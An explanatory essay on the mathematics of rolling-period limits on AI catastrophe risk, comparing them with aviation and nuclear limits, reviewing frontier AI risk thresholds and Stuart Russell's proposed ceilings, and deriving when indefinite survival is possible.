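# Why a constant rolling-period limit on AI risk leads to eventual catastrophe

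## What a rolling-period risk limit is and where such limits are used

A rolling-period risk limit caps the probability of a disaster within any period of a fixed length, whenever that period begins. For AI, the limit might be a 1% probability of catastrophe in any ten years. The limit has no end date, so it applies to the next ten years, the ten years that begin next March, and any ten years in the thirtieth century.

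A catastrophe here means a terminal event, such as human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over AI systems, after which nobody can take or refuse any further risk. The 1% does not include recoverable disasters, such as a financial crash, a cyberattack that shuts down a country's power grid or a pandemic that kills millions.

Under a 1% limit, the risk of catastrophe over the next ten years is never more than 1%. But the limit has no end date. If people take the full 1% risk in every decade, indefinitely, their probability of surviving throughout falls towards zero. The strength of this argument depends on some distinctions that the word "limit" tends to obscure.

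### Hazard, survival and the risk people actually run

The hazard is the probability of catastrophe in a period, given survival to the start of that period. The condition is needed because a species that is already extinct faces no further risk. Survival probability is the probability that no catastrophe has occurred by a given date, so it can never rise, even when the hazard falls. If the hazard is 1% in the 2030s and 1% again in the 2040s, survival probability is 99% at the end of 2039 and 98.01% at the end of 2049, because the second 1% applies only to the 99% of cases without a catastrophe in the first decade.

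In these terms the limit is a rule about hazards. Write h₁, h₂ and so on up to h₁₀ for the hazards of ten consecutive years. People comply if

1 − (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂) … (1 − h₁₀) ≤ 0.01

for every run of ten years, whichever year it starts in. If the hazard is the same every year, it can go as high as about 0.1%, or 1 in 1,000.

A state risk accrues for as long as a condition lasts. For example, if the world contains AI systems that could seize control, and people restrain them with safeguards that might fail, each further year adds another chance of failure. A transition risk comes once, with a step from one condition to another. When a developer first switches on a system more capable than its makers, part of the danger lies in that step and ends once the step has gone well. Both kinds of risk count toward the same limit. Under a limit of 1% over ten years, a state risk of 0.05% a year uses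 up about half the allowance, which leaves room in that window for one transition at about 0.5%. Once that transition is more than ten years in the past, there is room for another. A single transition is no great problem for a permanent limit, because its risk ends. The problem is a state risk that never ends or an endless series of transitions, which could happen if every new generation of AI systems brings its own.

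A limit also sets only the maximum risk allowed. A world with a limit of 1% per decade would comply if its actual risk per decade were 1%, one in a million, or zero. The probability of survival falls toward zero over time if the actual risk stays at the limit, or at some fixed nonzero fraction of it, but the existence of the limit does not by itself imply this.

The actual risk can also differ from the estimated risk. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024), a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, defines a risk threshold as a limit on how much *estimated* risk is acceptable. A regulator can compare only an estimate with the limit, so if the estimate is too low, a developer can comply in good faith while the true risk is well above 1%.

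### Rolling windows and calendar windows

Suppose the limit applied to calendar decades instead, allowing at most a 1% risk from 2030 to 2039, at most 1% from 2040 to 2049, and so on. Developers could hold back through the 2030s, then in December 2039 take a gamble with a 1% risk of catastrophe, and take another in January 2040. Each decade would stay within its limit, but the two gambles, only weeks apart, would together carry a risk of 1 − 0.99², or 1.99%. Any ten-year stretch that includes both, such as mid-2035 to mid-2045, would have nearly twice the intended risk. A rolling limit prevents this because it applies to every ten-year stretch. After the gamble in December 2039, nobody could take another of the same size until December 2049.

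A rolling-period limit requires somebody to keep a running account of how much risk recent years have used and how much present decisions will add in future years. If a developer releases a system that nobody can recall, any state risk from it counts against windows that have not yet begun.

The length of the window also affects how large a single risk can be. A limit of 0.1% in any one year permits almost the same total risk as a limit of 1% in any ten years, but only the ten-year limit allows a single 1% risk. Under any of these rules, risk keeps accumulating in the long run, because people may take about 1% every ten years for as long as the rule stands, whether the window rolls or follows the calendar.

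### Aviation and nuclear power

For decades, regulators in other industries have set numerical risk limits with no end date. Koessler and colleagues report that in US aviation, failures that would prevent an aircraft from continuing to fly and land safely should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. The figure dates back to a 1988 Federal Aviation Administration document. The British nuclear regulator considers a risk of death to a member of the public "unacceptable" above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year and "broadly acceptable" below 1 in a million. Koessler and colleagues also describe a non-numerical criterion, that risk be "as low as reasonably practicable". Where it applies, an operator cannot simply let risk rise to the numerical limit, so the actual risk should be below it.

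Each of these limits applies to one hour of flight or one year of operation at one plant, and none of them caps the total number of flight hours or plants. If airliners flew 100 million hours a year at exactly the permitted rate, one would crash in this way about every ten years.

The same holds for nuclear reactors. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author of the standard textbook on AI, discussed their safety in *The Man Who Wrote The Book On AI* (2025), an episode of the podcast The Diary Of A CEO. He said the industry started from a meltdown risk of about 1 in 10,000 a year and improved on it by a factor of 100 or 1,000. If the starting figure is each reactor's rate of core damage, an accident in which the fuel overheats and begins to melt, then one reactor that runs for 40 years has a 0.4% chance of such an accident, which an operator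 might well accept. A fleet of 400 reactors has an expected 400 × 1/10,000 = 0.04 accidents a year, or one in 25 years. The chance of at least one in those 25 years is about 63%, and the chance of two or more is about 26%. At 1 in a million a year, which Russell gives as the accepted level, the same fleet could expect one accident in 2,500 years.

Over a long enough time, then, a permanent limit on reactors also makes a core-damage accident nearly certain. This does not make the limit incoherent, because the loss is recoverable. A society can decide whether the electricity is worth one accident every so many years. Insurers can collect premiums from hundreds of plants over many years and pay for the one that fails, because the insurer, the claimants and the money all outlast the accident. Engineers can also find out what went wrong. According to Russell, recent estimates put the cost of the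 1986 Chernobyl accident at more than a trillion dollars, with perhaps tens of thousands of indirect deaths, but people survived to study it and to build other reactors differently.

None of this works for a terminal loss. The event can happen only once, so it has no rate, and nobody is left to pay or receive compensation. The chance to learn from accidents is also lost. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) make this last point about AI in particular in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a review by the organisation SaferAI. They observe that older high-risk industries improved their safety practices accident by accident, and that irreversible or global harm removes the feedback on which that improvement depended.

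One objection is that AI may also have smaller accidents first. Russell has described a conversation with the head of a leading AI company who regarded a Chernobyl-scale disaster as the best case, because governments would then regulate AI. This grim hope has some merit, but it requires a recoverable disaster to come before an unrecoverable one and to resemble it enough for the lessons to apply.

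### What exists for AI

When Koessler and colleagues wrote in 2024, AI developers had begun to set capability thresholds, which are levels of capability beyond which the developer must add safeguards. Companies did not appear to have clear limits on the likelihood and severity of harm. At the AI summit in Seoul that year, sixteen companies had promised to set out thresholds for intolerable risk, but they could express these through capabilities, safeguards or the context of deployment instead of a probability.

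Koessler and colleagues recommended that companies define risk thresholds, use them to help set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds, so they did not ask for a strict numerical rule either. They argued that a limit fixed in advance makes it harder for a company to justify whatever level of risk suits it. But they considered estimates of AI risk highly unreliable, and they worried that a binding number would give companies a reason to produce low estimates.

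In their example of a threshold, the likelihood that cybercriminals use an AI system to cause X amount of economic damage must not rise by more than Y percentage points. The example specifies no period of time, which is natural for a decision about a single release. But a limit per release does not restrict the number of releases, just as a limit per reactor or per company does not restrict the number of reactors or companies. If twelve developers each ran a 1% risk of catastrophe in the same ten years, and the risks were independent, the combined risk would be about 11%.

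Stelling and colleagues graded the published safety frameworks of twelve AI developers on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Every developer scored below 25% on defining a risk tolerance, which the reviewers take to mean the maximum risk a company will accept, expressed as a probability and a severity. The thresholds often relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" with no measurable condition behind them. Several companies measured their risk relative to that of competitors, which sets no upper limit on risk because every company would still comply if they all became more reckless together. The grades apply only to the documents, and a company may be stricter or laxer in practice.

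The legal texts don't set a number either. The EU's AI Act, as quoted by Koessler and colleagues, requires measures "proportionate to the risks" for the most powerful general-purpose models, and a remaining risk "judged to be acceptable" for systems in its high-risk category. California's SB-53, as Stelling and colleagues describe it, requires large developers to publish a framework and provides for fines of up to $1 million if they violate it. That could make a risk tolerance enforceable once one has been stated. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) finds that existing technical standards for AI risk mostly address narrow systems built before general-purpose models arrived. It lists setting risk criteria and deciding what risk to accept among the stages of risk management that still need work.

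A constant limit on AI catastrophe, stated as a probability over a set period, is therefore best treated as a proposal. Stelling and colleagues graded developers' frameworks as they stood in 2025, and companies revise them, so some later version may have gone further.

Russell's own proposal comes closest. In 2023 he told the US Senate, in *Written Statement of Stuart Russell*, that developers should have to demonstrate rigorously that their systems are safe before release, as makers of aircraft, medicines and nuclear plants do, but he gave no probability. By December 2025 he was giving figures. In the podcast he asked that companies prove the risk of extinction or loss of control to be below 1 in 100 million per year. In an interview with Whitworth (2025), *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don't understand the risks*, he gave a range from 1 in 100 million to 1 in a billion.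 In that interview he says "per year" only for the nuclear figure he argues from, and implies it for extinction.

Russell bases the number on two comparisons. The best nuclear plants reach a meltdown risk of about 1 in 10 million a year, and extinction is much worse than a meltdown, so the ceiling should be lower. For the other end of the range, he uses the natural rate of extinction-level events, such as asteroid impacts, which have happened very roughly once in 500 million years. He then chooses a figure in between. The argument is rough and arguably lenient. If Chernobyl killed tens of thousands of people and extinction would kill eight billion, a ceiling proportional to deaths would be closer to 1 in a trillion, a figure that came up in the same conversation.

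In the podcast, Russell compared his ceiling of 1 in 100 million per year with the 25% chance of extinction that he attributed to company heads, and concluded that AI systems would have to become millions of times safer. Whitworth quotes him as saying that they are 100,000 to a million times too dangerous. We can calculate how far a developer exceeds a limit only if the risk and the limit cover the same period, but the 25% has no period attached. If the whole 25% falls within a single year, it exceeds the ceiling by a factor of 25 million. If it is spread evenly over 25 years, each year's risk exceeds the ceiling by a factor of about a million.

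Russell has not kept to one figure since. In January he told Handelsblatt (2026) that the acceptable level of risk for human extinction would presumably be zero. A limit of zero would differ from a rolling-period limit because there would be no risk allowance to renew each period, though it is hard to see how a developer could prove compliance. He was less specific with NDTV, asking governments to set an acceptable level of risk for each type of consequence.

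A limit of 1% in any ten years is far laxer than Russell's ceiling. It allows a risk of about 1 in 1,000 a year, which is 100,000 times his 1 in 100 million. But the two limits have the same form, since his yearly allowance also renews without end. Russell himself says that at 1 in a billion a year, one would expect one extinction per billion years.

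## The mathematics of a risk that is renewed forever

If the probability of a catastrophe is the same every year, the average wait for one, in years, is 1 divided by that probability. Russell's remark that a risk of 1 in a billion a year means one extinction per billion years is an example of this rule. A rolling-period limit sets only a maximum for the risk, so on its own it implies a long average wait but doesn't show that a catastrophe will eventually happen.

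### A constant annual hazard

If the hazard is p every year, the probability of surviving one year is 1 − p, and the probability of surviving t years is (1 − p)ᵗ. Each year removes the same fraction of the remaining probability, so the probability of survival shrinks towards zero unless p is exactly zero.

The mean waiting time comes from adding these probabilities up. Humanity begins the first year for certain, the second with probability 1 − p, the third with probability (1 − p)², and so on. The expected number of years it begins, counting the year of the catastrophe, is

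1 + (1 − p) + (1 − p)² + (1 − p)³ + … = 1/p.

Multiplying the series by 1 − p removes only the leading 1, so p times the series equals 1, which confirms that the sum is 1/p. In *Survivorship curves and existential risk*, Sandberg shows the same fact graphically, with life expectancy as the area under a plot of survival probability against time. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) do the calculation in continuous time for a small constant hazard m unrelated to AI. They find that eventual extinction is certain and that humanity's expected lifespan is 1/m.

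The median wait, by which the survival probability has fallen to one half, is shorter than the mean. For small p it is about 0.69/p, where 0.69 is the natural logarithm of 2.

| Annual hazard | Survival over 100 years | Over 1,000 years | Over 10,000 years | Median wait | Mean wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 36.6% | 0.0043% | about 2 in 10⁴⁴ | 69 years | 100 years |
| 0.1% | 90.5% | 36.8% | 0.0045% | 693 years | 1,000 years |
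| 0.01% | 99.0% | 90.5% | 36.8% | 6,931 years | 10,000 years |
| 1 in 100 million | 99.9999% | 99.999% | 99.99% | 69 million years | 100 million years |

The chance of survival depends almost entirely on the hazard multiplied by the time, so nearly the same figures recur along the table's diagonals. Cutting the hazard tenfold makes the mean wait for catastrophe ten times as long, but the wait is finite in every row, including the last, which is Russell's ceiling. Over 10,000 years, about twice the length of recorded history, his ceiling would permit a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe, while a limit of 1% a year would permit near-certain catastrophe. Two limits that both lead to eventual catastrophe can therefore permit enormously different risks over any period that people plan for.

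The time to catastrophe also varies very widely around the mean. At a risk of 0.1% a year, the catastrophe has a one in twenty chance of coming within about 51 years and a one in twenty chance of taking about 3,000 years or more. The chance of surviving to the mean, 1,000 years, is only about 37%. The most likely single year for the catastrophe is the first, because a catastrophe in any later year requires surviving every year before it.

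A constant hazard is memoryless, meaning that the expected time until catastrophe doesn't depend on how long humanity has survived. At 0.1% a year, that time is 1,000 years at the start and still 1,000 years after 5,000 years of survival. Schultheis, Rothkopf and Koeppl (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting*, note that in continuous time only a constant hazard has this property at every moment. When the hazard is known and constant, a long run of safe years therefore makes catastrophe in the next year neither more nor less likely, although survival is evidence about the hazard when people are unsure what it is.

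Catastrophe is "certain" here in the sense that the probability of surviving forever is zero. At any finite date, the survival probability is still above zero, so there is no year by which the catastrophe must have happened.

### Bounds on the wait under a rolling limit

A rolling-period limit caps the probability of catastrophe at q in any window of W years. Suppose first that people use the whole allowance in each successive window, so that the probability of catastrophe in each one, given survival to its start, is exactly q. The earlier calculation for years then applies to windows. The probability of surviving n windows is (1 − q)ⁿ, and the catastrophe occurs, on average, in window number 1/q.

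A catastrophe in the nth window happens between (n − 1)W and nW years from the start. Averaging these bounds over n puts the mean wait between W(1 − q)/q and W/q years. For a limit of 1% in any ten years, that is between 990 and 1,000 years.

The mean wait for a catastrophe depends on when in each decade developers take the risk. If they take one 1% gamble at the start of every decade, the mean is 990 years. If they take it at the end, the mean is 1,000 years, and if they spread the risk evenly, it is about 995. The median wait is about 69 decades.

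All three patterns comply with the rolling version of the limit because each repeats every ten years. Repetition is the only way to use a rolling limit in full at all times. When a ten-year window moves forward by one day, it loses the hazard of its first day and gains the hazard of the day ten years later. Those two days must have the same hazard for both windows to carry exactly 1%. Chukova, Dimitrov and Khalil prove in *Characterization of probability distributions similar to the exponential* that a repeating failure rate is equivalent to a lack of memory at one fixed time. After surviving one full period, humanity would face the same prospects as at the beginning, although halfway through a period its prospects might be better or worse. *A note on distributions having the almost-lack-of-memory property*, a letter to a journal editor, shows that the probability of surviving n periods is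 therefore the probability of surviving one period, raised to the power n. So (1 − q)ⁿ is exact for a limit used in full, however the risk is distributed within the decade.

The actual risk may be lower than the limit allows. If the risk in each window of length W is at most q, the probability of surviving n windows is at least (1 − q)ⁿ, and the mean wait before a catastrophe is at least W(1 − q)/q. Under a limit of 1% in ten years, the chance of surviving a century is at least 90.4%, and the mean wait is at least 990 years. Both figures assume that the true risk, not just the estimated risk, stays within the limit.

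Obedience provides no upper bound at all. A world with a hazard of zero obeys the limit, and its mean wait is infinite.

The upper bound of W/q requires the opposite assumption, that people use *at least* q in every successive window. A weaker assumption, that the risk in every window is at least some positive amount f (a hazard floor), also gives an upper bound. The probability of surviving n windows is then at most (1 − f)ⁿ, so catastrophe is eventually certain, and the mean wait is at most W/f. For example, if people always use at least half of a 1% allowance, the mean wait is at most 2,000 years, and if they always use at least a tenth of it, 10,000 years.

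Catastrophe is certain even if the risk is intermittent, as long as people use the full allowance infinitely many times. If they use it in one decade of every century and run no risk in the other nine, the mean wait is at most 10,000 years. Now suppose they use it in the first decade, the second, the fourth, the eighth, the sixteenth and so on, with no risk in between. Each use multiplies the chance of survival by 0.99, and the uses never end, so catastrophe is still certain. But the mean wait is infinite, because each gap is twice as long as the one before while the chance of surviving to see it is only 1% smaller. The mean wait is finite only if the uses do not become too rare.

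The claim that a constant rolling-period limit leads to eventual catastrophe therefore depends on two premises. The first is that the limit renews forever. The second is that people keep taking enough of the risk it allows, or that some hazard persists whatever they do. This second premise is about human behaviour and the properties of AI systems, and does not follow from the arithmetic.

### Changing hazards and dependent years

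Nothing obliges the hazard to stay constant or to repeat. If the yearly hazards are h₁, h₂ and so on, survival probability after n years is the product

(1 − h₁)(1 − h₂)(1 − h₃) … (1 − hₙ).

Multiplying the factors is valid even when the risks in different years depend on each other, as AI risks plainly do. The same few companies build the systems, a flaw that nobody notices this year may still be there next year, and a near miss may frighten governments into action. The formula is the chain rule of probability, which says that the chance of two things both happening is the chance of the first multiplied by the chance of the second given the first. This rule holds for any events. Each hazard is conditional on survival up to that year, so hₙ already includes any influence of the past on year n.

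Dependence between decades can still matter greatly, because it affects the hazards themselves. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a widely used AI system has a hidden flaw that will cause a catastrophe within ten years. Without the flaw, the system is safe forever, and nobody ever builds another. The decades are then as dependent as they could be. The hazard is 1% in the first decade and zero after that, because surviving the first decade proves that the flaw was absent. The product is 0.99 × 1 × 1 × …, so humanity has a 99% chance of surviving forever. If instead every decade brings a new system with a 1% chance of a fatal flaw, given that all the earlier systems turned out well, the product falls to zero. Somebody who objects that the decades are correlated may be right to doubt that the hazard will stay at 1%, but a hazard that did stay at 1% would still lead to eventual catastrophe.

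Jagers and Zuyev (2020), in *Populations in environments with a soft carrying capacity are eventually extinct*, reach the same kind of conclusion about living populations without assuming that successive events are independent. They assume that each population has a carrying capacity, a size above which it does not grow on average, and that the chance of losing one individual at the next change, given the entire history so far, never falls below some fixed positive level. All such populations eventually die out. A population of fifty, for example, has a positive probability of fifty deaths in a row, and the carrying capacity prevents it from growing large enough to escape the recurring risk of extinction.

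The risk under layered safeguards can have a floor for a similar reason. Suppose that an AI catastrophe requires five safeguards to fail in the same year. The first fails with probability at least one in ten, whatever has happened before, and each of the others fails with probability at least one in ten once those before it have failed. The hazard is then at least 1 in 100,000 a year, so the mean wait is at most 100,000 years. More layers would lower the floor, but any fixed number of layers, each with a fixed minimum chance of failure, leaves a floor above zero.

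### The condition for surviving forever

A hazard floor is enough to make catastrophe certain, but catastrophe can also be certain without one. If every hazard is below 1, the probability of surviving forever is above zero when the cumulative hazard, h₁ + h₂ + h₃ + …, is finite, and zero when it is infinite.

The proof has two halves. Suppose first that the total is infinite. For any number x, 1 − x is no greater than e⁻ˣ, because the straight line 1 − x touches the curve e⁻ˣ at x = 0 and lies below it everywhere else. Applying this to every factor in the product gives

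survival probability after n years ≤ exp(−(h₁ + h₂ + … + hₙ)).

As the total in the brackets grows without limit, the right-hand side falls to zero, and survival probability falls with it.

Now suppose that the total is finite. Then there is some year N after which all the remaining hazards together add up to less than one half. For any two hazards a and b,

(1 − a)(1 − b) = 1 − a − b + ab ≥ 1 − a − b,

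and repeating the step extends this to any number of factors. The chance of surviving every year after N, given survival to N, is therefore at least 1 − ½ = ½. The chance of reaching N in the first place is a product of finitely many positive numbers, so it is positive. Long-run survival is at least half of that chance, which completes the proof. The condition that every hazard is below 1 excludes the case of a single year in which catastrophe is certain, which would bring survival to zero even with a finite total.

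The condition is easier to see in continuous time. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) write the probability of long-run survival as e raised to the power of minus the area under the hazard curve. This probability is positive if and only if the area is finite. They conclude that a catastrophe is avoidable only if, roughly, the world eventually grows ever safer. The hazard may still rise from time to time, provided that the total area remains finite.

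Growing safer is necessary, but it may not be enough. Take hazards of 1/2 in the first year, 1/3 in the second, 1/4 in the third and so on. They fall towards zero, and there is no positive level that they stay above. Survival probability after n years is

1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × … × n/(n + 1) = 1/(n + 1),

because each numerator cancels the denominator before it. Survival probability is 10% after nine years, 1% after 99 years and 0.1% after 999. It goes to zero, so catastrophe is certain. Yet the mean wait, which is the sum of the survival probabilities, is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + …, and this series grows without limit. The survival probability drops to one half after a single year while the mean wait is infinite, because a few extremely long futures dominate the average.

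If the hazards are instead 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, the squares of the first set, they fall fast enough. Since 1 − 1/k² equals (k − 1)(k + 1)/k², the product is

(1 × 3)/(2 × 2) × (2 × 4)/(3 × 3) × (3 × 5)/(4 × 4) × …

and almost everything cancels. Survival probability is 75% after one year, 55% after nine years and 50.5% after 99, and it levels off at exactly 50%. Here a record of survival changes the outlook. Anyone still alive after 99 years has about a 99% chance of surviving forever, whereas with the first set of hazards the corresponding chance is zero at every date.

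Both sets begin with hazards far above any proposed limit, but versions that start further along each series can meet a limit of 1% in any ten years. Hazards of 1/991, 1/992, 1/993 and so on give a risk of exactly 1% in the first decade and less in every ten-year window that starts later. Hazards of 1/28², 1/29², 1/30² and so on give a risk of about 0.97% in the first decade, and it also falls in later windows. The table compares both series with a constant hazard that uses the full allowance.

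| Hazard path, all within 1% in any ten years | Survival over 100 years | Over 1,000 years | Over 10,000 years | Forever | Mean wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant, full allowance used | 90.4% | 36.6% | 0.0043% | 0 | about 995 years |
| 1/991, 1/992, 1/993, … | 90.8% | 49.7% | 9.0% | 0 | infinite |
| 1/28², 1/29², 1/30², … | 97.2% | 96.5% | 96.4% | 96.4% | infinite |

A regulator who audited only the first decade could hardly distinguish these three worlds, and would find all of them in compliance. Yet humanity has a 96% chance of never suffering a catastrophe in one of them and no chance in the other two. The difference is how fast the hazard falls after the first decade, and a constant limit does not require it to fall at all. If the hazard declines roughly as 1 over the year number raised to some power, the total hazard over all years is finite only if that power is greater than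 1. A hazard that shrinks by a fixed percentage each year eventually falls faster still, so its total is also finite.

### Years at risk and backup copies

Eubanks (2008), in *Survival Strategies*, asked what it would take for anything to last forever, whether a species, a civilisation or the data on a hard drive. His definition of survival is deliberately bare: the thing survives while it remains in a given state, and its loss is permanent. He proposes a measure of total risk that he calls "years at risk". This is the number of years at the first year's hazard that would carry the same risk as the whole infinite future. If P₁ is the probability of surviving the first year and P the probability of surviving forever, then

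years at risk = ln P / ln P₁.

For the hazards 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, the total risk over all time equals the risk of about 2.4 years at the initial level. For the compliant path that begins at 1/28², the equivalent is about 28 years, and for any constant hazard it is infinite. A civilisation that starts with a hazard of 0.1% a year and wants a 90% chance of surviving forever must limit its total risk over all time to the equivalent of about 105 years at that initial hazard.

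Years at risk can be finite but very large. In one of Eubanks's examples, the hazard declines roughly in proportion to 1/n^(1 + ε), where n is the year number and ε is positive. There are 1.64 years at risk when ε = 1, about 10.6 when ε = 0.1, and about 100.6 when ε = 0.01. The total grows without limit as ε approaches zero. A society slightly on the safe side of the dividing line could therefore have a chance of surviving forever, but a very poor one.

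Eubanks uses backup copies to show how hazards might be made to fall. A drive with a 50% chance of failing in any year lasts two years on average. Suppose the owner adds one drive each year, keeps all the drives in independent locations and rebuilds any that fail from the survivors, so that year n begins with n working copies. The data disappear only if every copy fails in the same year, which has a probability of 1/2 in the first year, 1/4 in the second, 1/8 in the third and so on. The sum of these hazards is finite, and the chance that the data last forever is about 28.9%, equivalent to 1.79 years at a constant 50% annual risk. The number of copies need not grow exponentially, since one extra copy a year is enough.

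Even that is more than the owner needs. Sandberg and Armstrong (2012), in *Indefinite survival through backup copies*, show that the number of copies can grow as slowly as the logarithm of time. If each drive has a one-in-two chance of failing in any year, a schedule that reaches about 20 copies in year 1,000 and 40 in year 1,000,000 gives a positive chance of lasting forever. Half as many copies at each date would not be enough, because the hazard in year n would then be about 1/n, which falls too slowly. If the number of copies stops growing, they will eventually all fail in the same year. With ten drives, for example, the hazard stays at 1 in 1,024 a year.

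They also point out that if the hazard to each copy already falls in inverse proportion to time, one backup is enough to make lasting forever possible. The two sets of hazards worked out above illustrate this. If a single copy faces yearly hazards of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, it is certain to be lost eventually. If there are two independent copies, and the owner replaces either one when it fails, the chances of losing both in the same year are 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on. The backup raises the chance of lasting forever from zero to 50%.

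All of this depends on the copies failing independently. Eubanks therefore adds a constant yearly probability ε that something, such as a giant comet, destroys every copy at once. (This ε is unrelated to the one in the exponent.) The probability of surviving n years is then at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which falls to zero as n grows, however many copies there are. If the common cause has a probability of 1 in 10,000 a year, the 28.9% chance of lasting forever becomes zero, and the mean survival time is about 2,900 years. He concludes that a plan for indefinite survival has to eliminate every constant probability of universal destruction and leave only probabilities that keep declining.

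Sandberg and Armstrong expect such common causes to dominate in practice, at which point further copies bring no benefit. Some of these causes come from inside the scheme, such as an error in the system that detects and replaces lost copies, and a second independent system can guard against them. Others come from outside and affect every copy alike. Sandberg and Armstrong also consider risks that grow with the number of copies, as when a large collection of backups attracts terrorists.

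That last case seems closest to AI. The copies would have to be separate human populations, and an AI system that had seized control in one place might well search for the others. Separate settlements, which could help greatly against an asteroid, might do little against an adversary that can travel or communicate between them. If so, the common cause is the main hazard and has to be reduced directly.

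Eubanks reaches a similar view of civilisations by another route. Life as a whole has survived by being many and varied, but a single civilisation cannot rely on spare copies, so it has to keep getting better at predicting and avoiding threats, including those it creates. He imagines an intelligent robot, which could stand for a whole society, that can rewrite its own rules, and asks whether it will ever delete its rule against self-destruction. He appeals to Alan Turing's proof that no single procedure can determine, for every computer program, whether it eventually stops. By the same reasoning, no single procedure can determine, for every self-modifying system, whether it will eventually destroy itself. He therefore suggests reducing any civilisation's chance of survival by an unknown factor.

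This argument is weaker than the rest of Eubanks's paper. Turing's result rules out any single method that works for all programs, but engineers can still prove that a particular program behaves well, and Eubanks cites a project that builds tools for doing so. Also, a one-time reduction in the probability of surviving forever doesn't bring it to zero, as a constant yearly hazard does.

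## What uncertainty and a record of survival can show about the hazard

The calculations so far took the hazard as given, but nobody knows the hazard from AI. No catastrophe has happened yet, which rules out some hazards. How many it rules out depends mainly on the length of the record.

### 200,000 years of natural risk

Humans have a very long record of surviving natural dangers such as asteroids and supervolcanoes. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) uses this record to put an upper limit on the total natural hazard without listing every way nature might kill everyone. It starts from fossil evidence that *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. If the hazard was a constant μ per year, the probability of surviving T years is exp(−μT), so a higher hazard would have made it less likely that humans survived this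 long.

Suppose we rule out any hazard that would have given humanity less than a one-in-a-million chance of surviving this long. Then exp(−μT) must be at least 10⁻⁶, so μT can be at most 13.8. Dividing by 200,000 years gives a maximum hazard of 0.000069 a year, or about 1 in 14,500, which Snyder-Beattie and colleagues round to 1 in 14,000 and regard as an almost guaranteed upper bound. If we instead require at least a one-in-ten chance of survival, μT can be at most 2.3 and the annual hazard at most 1 in 87,000. The genus *Homo* goes back about 2 million years, ten times as far, so the one-in-ten standard lowers the maximum to 1 in 870,000 if earlier human species faced the same hazard as ours.

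These figures measure how surprising the record would be under a given hazard. The probability that the hazard is that high also depends on what a person believed before seeing the record.

Other evidence fits the bounds. The highest estimate that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues cite for mammals is 1.8 extinctions per million species-years, *Homo erectus* lasted over 1.7 million years, and mass extinctions have happened about once every 30 million years. Supervolcanoes fit less easily because, by one estimate, eruptions of more than 1,000 cubic kilometres happen every 17,000 years, more often than the 1 in 87,000 bound would allow if each one killed everybody. But the worst eruption of the past 2 million years came only 74,000 years ago, and it is unclear whether it put humanity in any danger of extinction.

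When the hazard changes over time, the same method limits only its average over the whole record. Suppose the hazard was negligible until 80 years ago and has been 1% a year ever since. Humanity would have had a 45% chance of getting through those 80 years, so its survival would not be very surprising. Averaged over 200,000 years, the same risk comes to 1 in 250,000 a year, which is well within the bound. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues therefore apply their result only to dangers that have stayed constant or declined, which leaves out nuclear weapons and AI. The result can still help when modern conditions may have changed a natural danger. For example, anyone who claims that natural diseases now carry a 1 in 1,000 annual risk of extinction must hold that modern conditions have multiplied the danger by somewhere between 14 and 870.

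### Four years of advanced AI

For AI, this reasoning excludes only very high hazards. If the record starts with the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, it is about four years long. At 95% confidence, four years without a catastrophe exclude any constant annual hazard p for which (1 − p)⁴ is below 5%, which means any p above 1 − 0.05^(1/4), or about 53%. A hazard of 50% a year would leave a 1 in 16 chance, or about 6%, of surviving four years, so the record cannot exclude it at that level of confidence.

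The starting date is arbitrary, but a different one would not help much. Ten safe years would exclude only hazards above 26% a year. Excluding a hazard of 1% a year would take about 300 safe years, 0.1% would take about 3,000, and Russell's ceiling of 1 in 100 million would take about 300 million. A regulator therefore could not confirm compliance with a strict limit by waiting to see whether a catastrophe occurs.

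Four safe years are still some evidence that the hazard is low. Someone who began by thinking that a hazard of 5% a year and a hazard of practically zero were equally likely should now assign a probability of about 55% to the hazard being practically zero. But developers have kept releasing more capable systems during those years, so the safe operation of a 2023 model is little evidence that a 2026 model is safe. If the hazard has been rising, even the 53% figure does not apply to the present year.

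### Whether survivors can trust their own record

People can only look back on a record in which humanity survived. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argued in *Anthropic Shadow* that people therefore systematically underestimate the frequency of catastrophes that destroy their observers.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues checked how far this could distort their bounds. They supposed that early humans could not study their own history until some further step happened, such as language, writing or science. They then recalculated the likelihood of each hazard given that this step came before extinction. If the step comes by chance at a constant rate, the distortion is small, no matter how rare the step is. In the extreme case, the bound of 1 in 14,000 weakens to about 1 in 12,000 and the bound of 1 in 87,000 to roughly 1 in 50,000.

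A high hazard leaves little time for science to develop. Suppose that a species typically lasts 1,000 years and that science typically takes a million years to appear. The rare species that achieves science will do so after about 1,000 years, so its scientists will find a much shorter history than human scientists do.

The distortion is severe only if science takes a nearly fixed time to appear. If it could never appear in under 195,000 years, all observers would find that their species had survived at least that long, whatever the hazard, and only the last 5,000 years of the human record would count as evidence. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find such a fixed timetable implausible. At a hazard of 1 in 10,000 a year, the chance of surviving 200,000 years is e⁻²⁰, or about 1 in 500 million (their paper gives 1 in 200 million). Anyone who uses a fixed timetable to defend a hazard that high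 has to accept that humanity was that lucky, and that an early start for science was even less likely. The archaeological record suggests a less rigid timetable, since some people in Africa made art and advanced tools as early as 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before such behaviour became widespread in Europe and western Asia.

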